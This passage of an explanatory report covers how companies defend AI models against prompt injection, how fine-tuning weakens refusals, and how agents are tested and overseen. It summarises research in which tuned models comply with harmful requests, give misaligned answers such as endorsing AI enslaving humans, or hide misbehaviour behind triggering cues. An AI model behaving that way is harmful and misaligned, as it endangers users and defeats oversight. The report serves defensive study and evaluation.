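For work that needs the whole combination, the usual compromise is a confirmation step, in which the assistant drafts an email and waits for the employee to approve it. This requires little engineering, but it depends on people's attention. Debenedetti and colleagues warn of user fatigue, and Willison fears that people who see constant requests will approve everything. He notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. An employee can easily approve "Send this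 email?" by reflex, but has a reason to look if the request shows that the recipient's address came from a file that three other people can edit. CaMeL's labels contain the information needed to write such a request.

Policies of the kind CaMeL uses require far more work. Someone has to decide which data each tool may receive and from whom, and update those decisions when the company adds tools or changes who can see what. AgentDojo's small banking test alone has 11 tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports running CaMeL without any policies, partly because choosing among the many possible ones would have been arbitrary. A company has to make those choices, and a bad one either leaks data or frustrates an employee. The label tracking also has to be exact. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter failed to track a secret or treated untrusted text as trusted.

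Most companies probably buy their assistants, so they can't rebuild them around a design like this. They can still ask the vendor whether untrusted text can trigger an action, and refuse connections that create the lethal trifecta. David C also advises companies to log what the assistant reads and does, and to investigate failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually need several tries. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection completely, and suggests that a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

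In Proofpoint's survey, half of the organisations with AI security controls had still experienced a suspected or confirmed AI incident, TechInformed reports. The figure covers incidents of every kind and doesn't show that the controls were useless, since companies that use more AI may have both more controls and more incidents. David C sees a precedent in SQL injection, which became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. Safer defaults would also be the most helpful measure for workplace assistants, because a vendor can write one policy for sending email and ship it to every customer, each of which would otherwise have to work out its own.

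## Checking a model again after fine-tuning

A customer that fine-tunes a model may undo some of the supplier's safety training. An insurer, for example, might fine-tune a model on thousands of past letters to make it write in the house style. This changes the same weights that the supplier adjusted during safety training. Afterwards the model may answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, even if the letters were harmless.

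### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories from OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share that received a 5, the most harmful grade.

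| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

After fine-tuning, models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other harmful requests, so an average across categories can hide a problem in the one that matters most to a particular company. Safety also generally fell further when each training step changed the weights more or used fewer examples.

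Qi and colleagues also tried mixing in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. Adding 500 of them to Alpaca cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still more than three times its rate before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 did not lower the rate further.

Both of those models are now old, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a similar problem in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. After training on only 100 Alpaca examples, the standard Llama 3 model complied with 75.4% of harmful requests. Two versions that had complied with none before training complied with 59.6% and 85.7% afterward. Other abilities, such as answering science questions, declined much less. A company that checks only whether its model still performs its intended task could therefore miss most of the damage.

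### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on bad data for one task can also affect its answers on other subjects. In February 2025 researchers reported that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Nature*.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including some that recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The misalignment rate was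 about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three control conditions helped to narrow down the cause:

- Some models trained on secure code.
- Others trained on the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching.
- A third group trained to comply with harmful requests.

None showed similar misalignment. Because the code was identical in the second condition, Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. A model trained to slip flaws into a customer's code may learn something more general about harming people.

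The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. A test of only such requests would miss emergent misalignment, so a company also needs to ask its model ordinary questions. The 20% figure does not estimate how often customers would see misaligned answers, because the researchers selected the eight questions, and they acknowledge that their tests may not predict practical harm.

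Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many could train one on bad advice by mistake. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with incorrect advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. But a language model wrote these wrong answers. When the researchers used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. So a company that trains a model on its own staff's mistakes may run less risk than one that uses unchecked examples generated by a model.

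### Proposed mechanisms

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI think that the bad examples strengthen a "persona" the model had already learned from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most influential one "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the tuned models' activations suppressed misalignment. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed as a result. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open-weight models.

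The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues' insecure-code model stopped giving misaligned answers after further training on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a sharp fall in misaligned answers from another model after 40 examples. But a low score after such a repair doesn't prove that the misalignment is gone, because other researchers have found repaired models that pass the standard tests yet misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues.

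In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation. They used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which became more misaligned.

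These results are evidence against the idea that a tuned model adopts one villainous character in every context. The steering experiments still show that certain features can produce the behaviour when active. Li and colleagues' work is more useful for testing because it suggests where harm is likely to appear. A company should write some of its test questions in the same format as its training data and on related subjects.

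It is less clear why models lose refusals after harmless training. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that practice in being helpful might work against refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* points instead to a fragile mechanism near the model's output, which would explain why refusal declines more than other skills.

### Whether ordinary business tuning is at risk

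An obvious objection is that most business tuning is too narrow or too light to cause such problems. Recent work gives it considerable support.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

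shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If bad answers rise from 10% to 55%, the shift is 0.5. Ministral 3 14B had the highest average shift, 0.565. The two newest of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, averaged 0.079 and 0.001. Control models, which were trained on good answers to the same prompts for 12 of the datasets, hardly changed.

The result for Qwen may not hold for other training methods. The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Because Qwen's design is unusual, the add-on left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched. Gemma's average shift was low, but its shift in deception was 0.425. The researchers trained each combination only once, so another run could give a different result.

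In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) studied harmless tuning for particular tasks, which is closer to what businesses do. They used LoRA to train four small models on mathematics, science and reading questions, and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 5.1% of the prompts before tuning and between 3.6% and 7.8% afterwards, depending on the task. Qwen3 4B started at 27% and became safer after tuning on three of the four tasks.

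Qwen3 8B's score for harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on multiple-choice questions, but this apparent failure was partly a measurement error. The Qwen models trained this way often replied to open questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these replies unsafe. Results also depended on which harmful prompts were used. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set and less safe on another.

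The objection therefore seems right about emergent misalignment, which is unlikely when the training answers are correct. It is weaker for refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found severe losses after very little training, although the researchers updated all of Llama 3's weights in that experiment. Keeping the training data narrow isn't a safeguard either, since insecure code is a narrow subject and training on it can cause emergent misalignment. A company can't predict from these studies which result it will get, but it can find out with a fairly cheap test.

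### A before-and-after test

The company should choose its test prompts before it starts tuning and keep them out of the training data. Otherwise, staff may be tempted to pick prompts that the tuned model handles well. The set should include harmful requests, ordinary questions and examples of the model's actual work. It should also include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, because a model that avoids harm by refusing everything is useless.

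Staff then run the whole set on the original and tuned models with the same instructions and settings. They compare refusals, harmful answers and task quality, and count incoherent answers separately. They should repeat the test whenever they change the training data, the base model or the standing instructions.

Suppose an insurer tests both models on 500 harmful requests:

| Answer | Original model | Tuned model |
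|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 470 | 425 |
| Safe answer without a refusal | 20 | 45 |
| Harmful answer | 10 | 30 |

Refusals fell by 45, but harmful answers rose by only 20, because the tuned model gave safe answers to some of the requests it no longer refused. A company that counted only refusals would overstate the increase in harmful answers.

To tell whether the rise could be chance, the insurer should compare the models prompt by prompt. Say that both gave harmful answers to 6 prompts, only the original did so on 4, and only the tuned model did so on 24. Then:

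difference = (24 − 4) ÷ 500 = 4.0 percentage points

standard error = √[24 + 4 − (24 − 4)² ÷ 500] ÷ 500 ≈ 1.04 points

95% confidence interval = 4.0 ± 1.96 × 1.04 ≈ 2.0 to 6.0 points

The interval excludes zero, so the rise is probably real. With 50 prompts and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −2.5 to 10.5 points, and the insurer couldn't tell whether tuning had done any harm. Even 500 prompts can't prove that a model is safe, because if the tuned model had given no harmful answers, its true rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 0.6%.

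The calculation also assumes that the judge graded every answer correctly. Staff can check the grades that matter most by reading the answers to the 28 prompts on which the models differed. If the rise is real, the insurer could add safety examples, train more gently or put a guardrail around the model, and then run the test again. A published fix may not work. SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA designed to preserve safety, usually reduced harmful answers in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, but it made Qwen3 8B less safe after training on science questions.

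### Who does the checking

Fine-tuning services can do some of this work for their customers. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI was screening customers' training data in 2023, but its filter flagged none of the 100 explicitly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. They told OpenAI about their findings before publishing, so the result is weak evidence of what the company checks now.

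Harmless training data can weaken a model's safety, and even a much better filter would not solve that problem. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on 100 harmless examples, chosen for their effect on safety, raised compliance with harmful requests to over 70%, compared with only 13% for 100 chosen at random. Standard filters struggle to spot such examples because nothing in them is objectionable. A supplier would have to test the tuned model itself, as Qi and colleagues recommend. Customers should ask whether the supplier does this and whether they can see the results.

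A company that tunes an open-weight model has no supplier to screen its data unless it hires one. If an outside partner does the training, the contract can require the partner to provide test results for both the original and tuned models. A company that downloads a model someone else has tuned is in a harder position. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 such models on Hugging Face built from four small originals, and notes that organisations often have to decide whether to use one without full details of its training. They can still run the same test on the tuned model and the original.

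The studies described here tested models that researchers had tuned or downloaded, so they don't show how many companies test their own. Customers' usual checks may not cover safety. OpenAI's advice for switching models, for example, doesn't separately mention refusals or harmful answers.

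## How companies test and limit AI agents

Staff can test a fine-tuned model by reading and grading its answers one at a time. An agent also takes actions, often many in a row, and an early mistake can spoil later actions. A company can test the agent more thoroughly, or it can limit what the agent does before a person steps in. The teams with the best-documented practices rely mostly on limits.

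### What agent builders reported in 2025

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that already had real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results are based on the interviews and the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

| Practice | Share | Basis |
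|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the agent's work | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| A language model judges the agent's work | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| The team uses models without further training | 14 of 20 (70%) | Interviews |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 15 of 20 (75%) | Interviews |
| The team uses closed models | 17 of 20 (85%) | Interviews |
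| The agent follows a workflow that the team set in advance | 16 of 20 (80%) | Interviews |

Every survey question was optional, so the percentages are based on different numbers of respondents. Of the 31 people who answered the question about evaluation, 74% said they use human checks. If they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% includes everyone who uses human checks at all, although Pan and colleagues describe these teams as depending primarily on them. The interviews partly support that description, since every team that used an LLM judge also had people review its work.

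The sample isn't random either. The researchers began with teams they knew at large technology companies, then looked for more variety, and advertised the survey at events in Berkeley and on social media. Some participants are technology companies or agent start-ups, which have more expertise than a typical deployer. The sample leaves out companies that tried agents and gave up. The study's funders include Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, which all sell AI products. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how builders approach the work, and advise against reading them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

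The interviews include several examples of these restrictions. One agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. Its team has fixed the steps and their order, so the agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent works out how to do each step. Another agent investigates software failures. It can read data from the live systems but can't change them, so it writes a bug report for an engineer. Agents with more freedom usually work in a sandbox, a copy of the system where automated checks run before any change goes live. One team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it.

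Teams also consider possible mistakes when deciding who will use an agent. Of the surveyed agents, 52% mainly serve the company's own staff. Interviewees said they often started with staff because errors do less harm there and an expert is nearby.

Most teams avoid fine-tuning because they would have to pay for it again whenever a supplier replaces the model. Even prompts can stop working after an upgrade, and some teams run an old model beside the new one because part of their agent depends on how the old model behaves.

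### Why short runs are safer

The interviewed teams gave several reasons for limiting steps, including the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of an agent's plans and the time that long runs take. Simple arithmetic supplies another. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a task of n steps succeeds only if every step does:

chance of success = pⁿ

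| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete the longer task 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

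A person who checks the work along the way can make a long task much more likely to succeed. If an employee reviews a 100-step task after every 10 steps and notices and corrects 80% of the faulty stretches, the chance that a 10-step stretch ends with an uncorrected error falls from 9.6% to 1.9%, and the chance that the whole task succeeds rises from 37% to 82%. If the employee notices only half of the faulty stretches, the chance of success rises to 61%.

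Real errors are rarely independent, so these figures are only a guide. An agent might never fail on nine tasks out of ten, but get each step right only 90% of the time on the tenth. Its average reliability per step is 99%, yet it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, because its errors fall on the same few tasks. An agent may also notice and correct a mistake, which the formula doesn't account for. A company should therefore measure success on whole tasks rather than calculate it from the reliability of single steps.

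### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a company runs its agent on 300 realistic tasks and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The company can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is not much above 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just below that. In general, the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is:

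1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

A failure rate of 1% may be tolerable for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but it means 100 wrong payments a month for an agent that pays 10,000 invoices in that time. Testing to confirm a lower failure rate quickly becomes expensive, especially if people have to grade the results. The table assumes five minutes of grading per run.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Grading time | Wrong payments a month at that rate |
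|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 25 hours | 100 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 250 hours | 10 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 1 |

The calculation also requires test tasks that resemble the agent's real work. It does not account for an attacker, who will look for the one invoice that fools the agent. If the supplier changes the model, the old test runs are no longer good evidence about the new model.

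A hard limit avoids much of this difficulty, because it works even when the company doesn't know how often the agent fails. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* gives the example of a purchasing agent, which needs spending limits, records and a way to interrupt mistakes if it can place orders without approval rather than just read a supplier's catalogue. If the ordering system rejects any order above $200 and stops the agent after $20,000 in a month, the company knows the maximum the agent can spend. Getting the same assurance about an agent with no spending limit would take an enormous number of test runs. The limit doesn't make the orders correct, though, so the company still needs tests to find out whether the agent is worth using.

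### Why companies seldom use published benchmarks

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who develop safety benchmarks in companies and universities. Those in industry said they didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate their own deployed systems. They relied on red teaming, records of what users did and user feedback, and they kept changing their tests in response.

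Participants said that people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer of a mental-health benchmark needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree. Another participant thought that benchmarks should record such disagreement, since a stereotype in one country may mean little in another. A company serving customers in one country may need a clearer answer than such a benchmark can give.

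Published tests also become less useful over time. Once the questions are public, developers may train models on them, which raises scores without making the models safer. When every model gets a high score, a buyer can't use the benchmark to choose between them. Older tests can also miss new harms. One participant mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older test of health misinformation would not cover. He gives each of his datasets an expected expiry date and updates them regularly. The other four participants had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

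Developers have little reason to keep a benchmark current if they don't know whether anyone uses it. One developer put his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any company had adopted it. Li and colleagues suggest that standards bodies such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect this information and pass it to developers. They also want companies to publish at least an outline of how they test for safety.

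Five interviews, mostly with people from the researchers' own networks, can't show how common these problems are. The participants also worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language, which concern what a model says more than what an agent does. People can more easily agree that paying the wrong supplier is a mistake than agree on what makes a remark harmful.

Agents pose a different problem because their tasks depend on each company's own tools and data. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues worked in regulated fields with no public data and spent months collecting and labelling examples. One company sells voice agents that use different tools and local phrases for each client, so a standard test would suit none of them well. Mistakes can also take a long time to appear. The team behind the insurance agent may learn of an error only when someone loses money or a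 patient's approval is late. Coding agents are a partial exception because a program passes or fails its tests within minutes.

All five teams that had benchmarks had built their own, and four of the teams used existing material such as support tickets, logs and test cases. Teams commonly started with a small set of questions and expert-approved answers, then added cases from real use after an expert had reviewed them. This is probably the most useful testing practice in the study for an ordinary company to copy, because it needs no access to the model's internals and the company can rerun the same set whenever the supplier changes the model.

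Open-source tools can automate some of the testing. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs a model or an agent through a set of tasks and scores the results. Microsoft's PyRIT sends a system hostile requests, then rewords them and continues the conversation to see whether repeated attempts succeed. Garak, which Nvidia maintains, scans a model for known weaknesses using a library of ready-made attacks. A company could use Inspect to test an agent on its own support tickets, and use PyRIT and Garak to look for security flaws before release.

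Tools for testing AI agents are easier to find than evidence that businesses use them. Microsoft developed PyRIT for its own red team, but Microsoft is a supplier with a large security staff, so it may not be typical of other businesses. Download counts wouldn't show how widely businesses use the tools, because they don't distinguish a bank that tests every release from a student who tries the software once. A company that uses the tools also has to do the hardest part itself, which is to decide what its agent should do in each case and recognise when it has done something else.

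### What executives reported in 2026

Most of the later evidence comes from surveys of executives, who may know little about how an agent works but should know what their organisation allows it to do. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) gives the most detail on controls. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a survey presented by the consultancy Avanade. IBM (2026) surveyed technology executives about incidents, and IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* reports a separate survey in Europe and the Middle East. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) summarises two surveys by Deloitte.

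All four sponsors sell AI systems or advice about them, so they benefit if executives conclude that their controls are inadequate.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| EY, July to August 2026 | 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, all at organisations that use agents | 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 6% have monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents |
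| Avanade, in Help Net Security | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | For each of five kinds of AI, 54% to 59% say their team's systems can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval |
| IBM, January to April 2026 | 2,000 technology executives worldwide | An average of 54 agent incidents in the past year |
| IBM, September 2026 | 3,221 executives in eight countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | 35% run agents in production, and 37% say their governance can scale with agents |
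| Deloitte, April to June 2026, in News Anyway | 501 senior business leaders in the US | 15% have large-scale deployments of several coordinated agents |
| Deloitte's 2026 enterprise report, in News Anyway | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries | 21% have a mature governance model for agents |

EY's 41% is a share of organisations that already use agents, not of all businesses. EY's announcement doesn't include the survey question, but its examples of material decisions include starting financial transactions, which 21% of organisations allow, and signing and carrying out contracts, which 19% allow. The Avanade figures cover a much wider range of software, including chatbots, predictive models and robotic process automation, which often just repeats a fixed routine, such as copying figures from one form to another. A program that does this without review is much less worrying than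 an agent that signs contracts.

The figures of 6%, 21% and 37% measure different kinds of readiness for agents. EY's 6% reported three capabilities across most or all of their agents. Deloitte's 21% judged their governance mature, and IBM's 37% judged that theirs would cope with growth. A company can easily miss EY's standard and still have some controls. In the same EY survey, 52% monitored most or all of their agents live, and 65% could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access.

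EY's results are consistent with the short runs that Pan and colleagues found. An agent can sign a contract in three steps, or take 100 steps to write a report that nobody has to act on. A step limit restricts how long an agent works alone, but gives little protection if one of the permitted steps is to transfer money.

The incident figures need similar care. In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported at least one agent problem in the past year, but that includes wrong actions that were blocked in time, and EY didn't measure severity. IBM defined an incident as an unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct, so some of the 54 incidents a year at the average organisation are cases where human review worked. IBM's respondents rated 17% of incidents as severe, meaning that they took more than four hours to contain. That is about nine a year for the average organisation, though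 a few companies with very many incidents could account for much of that average.

In IBM's September survey, 80% of executives said an AI incident had reached the board or top management in the past year. Only 40% of those organisations cited a change in AI governance policy as a response, but Market Business News points out that a company could have retrained staff or changed its software without changing its policy.

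EY found that the 6% with all three capabilities contained mistakes better. Of those that reported wrong actions by an agent, 77% had stopped every one before it took effect, compared with 62% of the other organisations that reported them. EY warns that this doesn't show that the capabilities caused the difference. The comparison may understate the difference, because a company without good monitoring may not know about the wrong actions it failed to stop. But executives who describe their controls generously may describe their results generously too, which would overstate the difference.

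### Neglect or good judgement

One explanation for these practices is that companies neglect safety research that could help them. Pan and colleagues' interviewees put quality and correctness ahead of security, although 69% of the agents in the survey retrieve confidential data. When the researchers asked builders to rank their challenges, 38% put technical performance first and 3% put governance first. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a poll of 500 business leaders in the American technology industry. They said that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight, and 85% said that their organisation put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting.

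The other explanation is that simple limits are the sensible choice, given what research can guarantee. No published method can certify that an agent will choose correctly on its hundredth step, and a company would need thousands of graded runs to show that serious mistakes are rare. Read-only access, by contrast, prevents an agent from deleting records as long as the access system works. Security researchers recommend much the same approach against injected instructions, so a company that restricts its agents' permissions is following research that its staff may not have read.

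The second explanation is more convincing for the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. These teams chose their models by trying them on real tasks, and many could explain why they had turned down more sophisticated methods. They had also put an agent into use, perhaps partly because they kept it simple. But their reasons don't justify every omission. A team without a fixed set of test cases can't easily tell whether a new model has made its agent worse, and if the team relies on user feedback, users will discover many of the faults.

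The evidence of neglect is stronger in the wider market, though companies there mostly neglect basic measures. Among companies in the Avanade survey that had introduced AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. In IBM's study of technology executives, 70% said that teams were introducing technology faster than the IT department could track. A company can't defend its simple limits as a considered choice if it doesn't know which agents it has or what they can access. It can fix this by listing its agents and recording an owner and a set of permissions for each, which doesn't require interpretability or a new benchmark.

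When executives in IBM's September survey wanted to deploy AI faster than their governance allowed, 56% said they continued within agreed risk limits and 33% said they waited. Continuing is reasonable if the limit is a spending cap that software enforces, but much less so if it is a written policy that no system checks. Many of these companies also depend on suppliers' controls that they can't see, and only 21% of the executives said their organisation continuously monitors its suppliers' AI risks.

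### Whether people can keep up

Most of these arrangements depend on a person noticing mistakes. Human review probably works well for many of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied, because the reviewer is an expert who used to do the task. A nurse who reads a draft request for insurance approval knows what it should contain, and has time to read it because the agent has saved her the work of writing it. Speed seldom matters in these jobs. Two-thirds of the agents in the survey could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a person to check their work.

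Having employees approve agents' requests becomes much harder with many agents. Suppose a company has 200 agents and each asks for approval 50 times a day. If an employee needs one minute for each request, the 10,000 requests take 167 hours, a full day's work for about 21 people. One person could review them all in a day only by spending three seconds on each, which is too little time to read a contract. In the same eight hours or so, that person could spend a full minute on each of the 500 most important requests.

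Survey responses suggest that oversight is already patchy. In EY's agent survey, 62% said that capable human judgement covered most or all of their agents, but only 23% applied it consistently to every one. In the Avanade survey, 45% believed that people in their organisation used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable. Neither figure measures how many mistakes reviewers miss. A company that counts an approval click as a safeguard should measure this, for example by adding a few known errors to the review queue and counting how many its staff catch.

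IBM's study of technology executives gives some evidence that manual control works less well as companies use more AI. Among organisations that rely on manual governance, wider AI use was associated with a higher risk of incidents. Organisations that build controls into their systems ran 16 times as many agents as those with manual governance but had 25% fewer incidents. IBM sells such systems, and companies with 16 times as many agents probably differ in other ways, such as having more engineers. Built-in controls could still plausibly reduce incidents, because software can check every order against a spending limit without the mistakes people make when they are tired.

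Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed use an LLM judge to help decide which responses people should read. The judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review those with low scores. They also review a random sample of those with high scores, because the judge can be confident and wrong. If experts check 300 randomly chosen high-scoring responses each month and find no errors, the company can put the error rate among the other high-scoring responses at no more than about 1%, by the same calculation as before. If they do find errors, the company can send more responses to people until it has corrected the judge.

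A company can't rely on an average error rate for actions it can't undo. If an agent sends thousands of routine replies, checking a sample can be enough, but an agent should still wait for a person's approval before it signs a contract or pays a new supplier. Companies will face pressure to relax that rule. In Deloitte's survey of American leaders, 61% expect agents to run most of their processes with little or no human involvement by 2030, but only 16% say their processes are ready for this now.

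Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. EY's criteria for effective oversight include attention, information, capability, authority and a tested procedure for exceptions. An employee who sees an agent paying the wrong supplier needs a way to stop it at once, but about a third of the organisations in EY's survey didn't report having one.

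## Why findings stall inside companies, and what pushes companies to act

When an employee can see that an agent is faulty but can't stop it, better research on agents won't solve the problem. Social scientists have studied obstacles like this for years, mostly by interviewing the people whose job is to make AI systems fair, safe and explainable. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 of these studies and found that companies take the work more seriously than they did in 2019, but that the people who do it still lack training, time and suitable tools.

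### What practitioners have reported since 2019

The team started with 45 papers it already knew, searched databases by keyword and followed citations in both directions. It kept only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people working in industry. Of the 161 studies it had found by August 2025, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is a good guide to what practitioners think gets in their way but offers little evidence about which remedies work.

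Awareness of AI ethics has grown. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Vaast (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is some of the best evidence of change because it comes from the same people at both times, while an old survey and a new one usually have different respondents.

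Companies have also created jobs for this work. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts did much of the fairness testing, often after a public complaint. More studies since 2023 describe engineers, designers and policy analysts with dedicated roles, and some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Published toolkits have spread too. Habiba and colleagues (2025) found that practitioners now adapt the output of explanation methods such as SHAP to the people who will read it.

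### Barriers inside companies

Staff who have a tool may still use it incorrectly. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people assigned to responsible AI often lack the necessary expertise. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists who trusted charts from interpretability tools without fully understanding them, and who then explained away a model's suspicious behaviour. A lender's analyst who made this mistake could approve a credit model that relies on an error in the data. In another study, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other details, such as a job title.

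Trained staff also need time, and nearly every paper mentions a lack of support from the organisation. A product team often sets the schedule and budget for the people who check for bias. Participants in a study by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) said that unreasonable deadlines limited them to superficial checks. The problem is worse at start-ups and small businesses. Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that staff there recognised the value of testing for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it.

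Many tools and guidelines don't fit the system that a company is building. Bughin (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, and found that their organisations struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology companies, mainly because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development. A fairness toolkit made for classifiers can compare loan approval rates between men and women, but a support chatbot has no approval rate. Its owner may instead want to test whether it gives worse help to customers who make spelling mistakes.

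One remedy is to design tools with the people who will use them. Ten practitioners helped design Farsight, a tool that lets developers identify possible harms during prototyping. But only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something new for a particular application, industry or stage of development. Most of the others that discussed the problem just called for better tools.

Companies also struggle to involve outsiders who would notice problems their own staff miss. Hopkins and colleagues (2025) reported that attempts to bring subject experts into model evaluation failed because the budget was too small and the timetables didn't match, even though the internal teams wanted their help. In healthcare, every study in the review found that privacy rules made it hard for developers to share data with clinicians. Customers usually become involved too late to influence the basic design, though they can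 still report faults.

These findings come mainly from Western companies. Deng and colleagues count 130 papers with American participants, 62 with participants from Britain or the rest of Europe, and only nine with participants from Asia. Their review gives a much lower American share elsewhere, so the exact balance is uncertain. The barriers may differ between countries. Di (2023), for instance, found Chinese practitioners more optimistic than Americans about the social effects of big data and less concerned about privacy.

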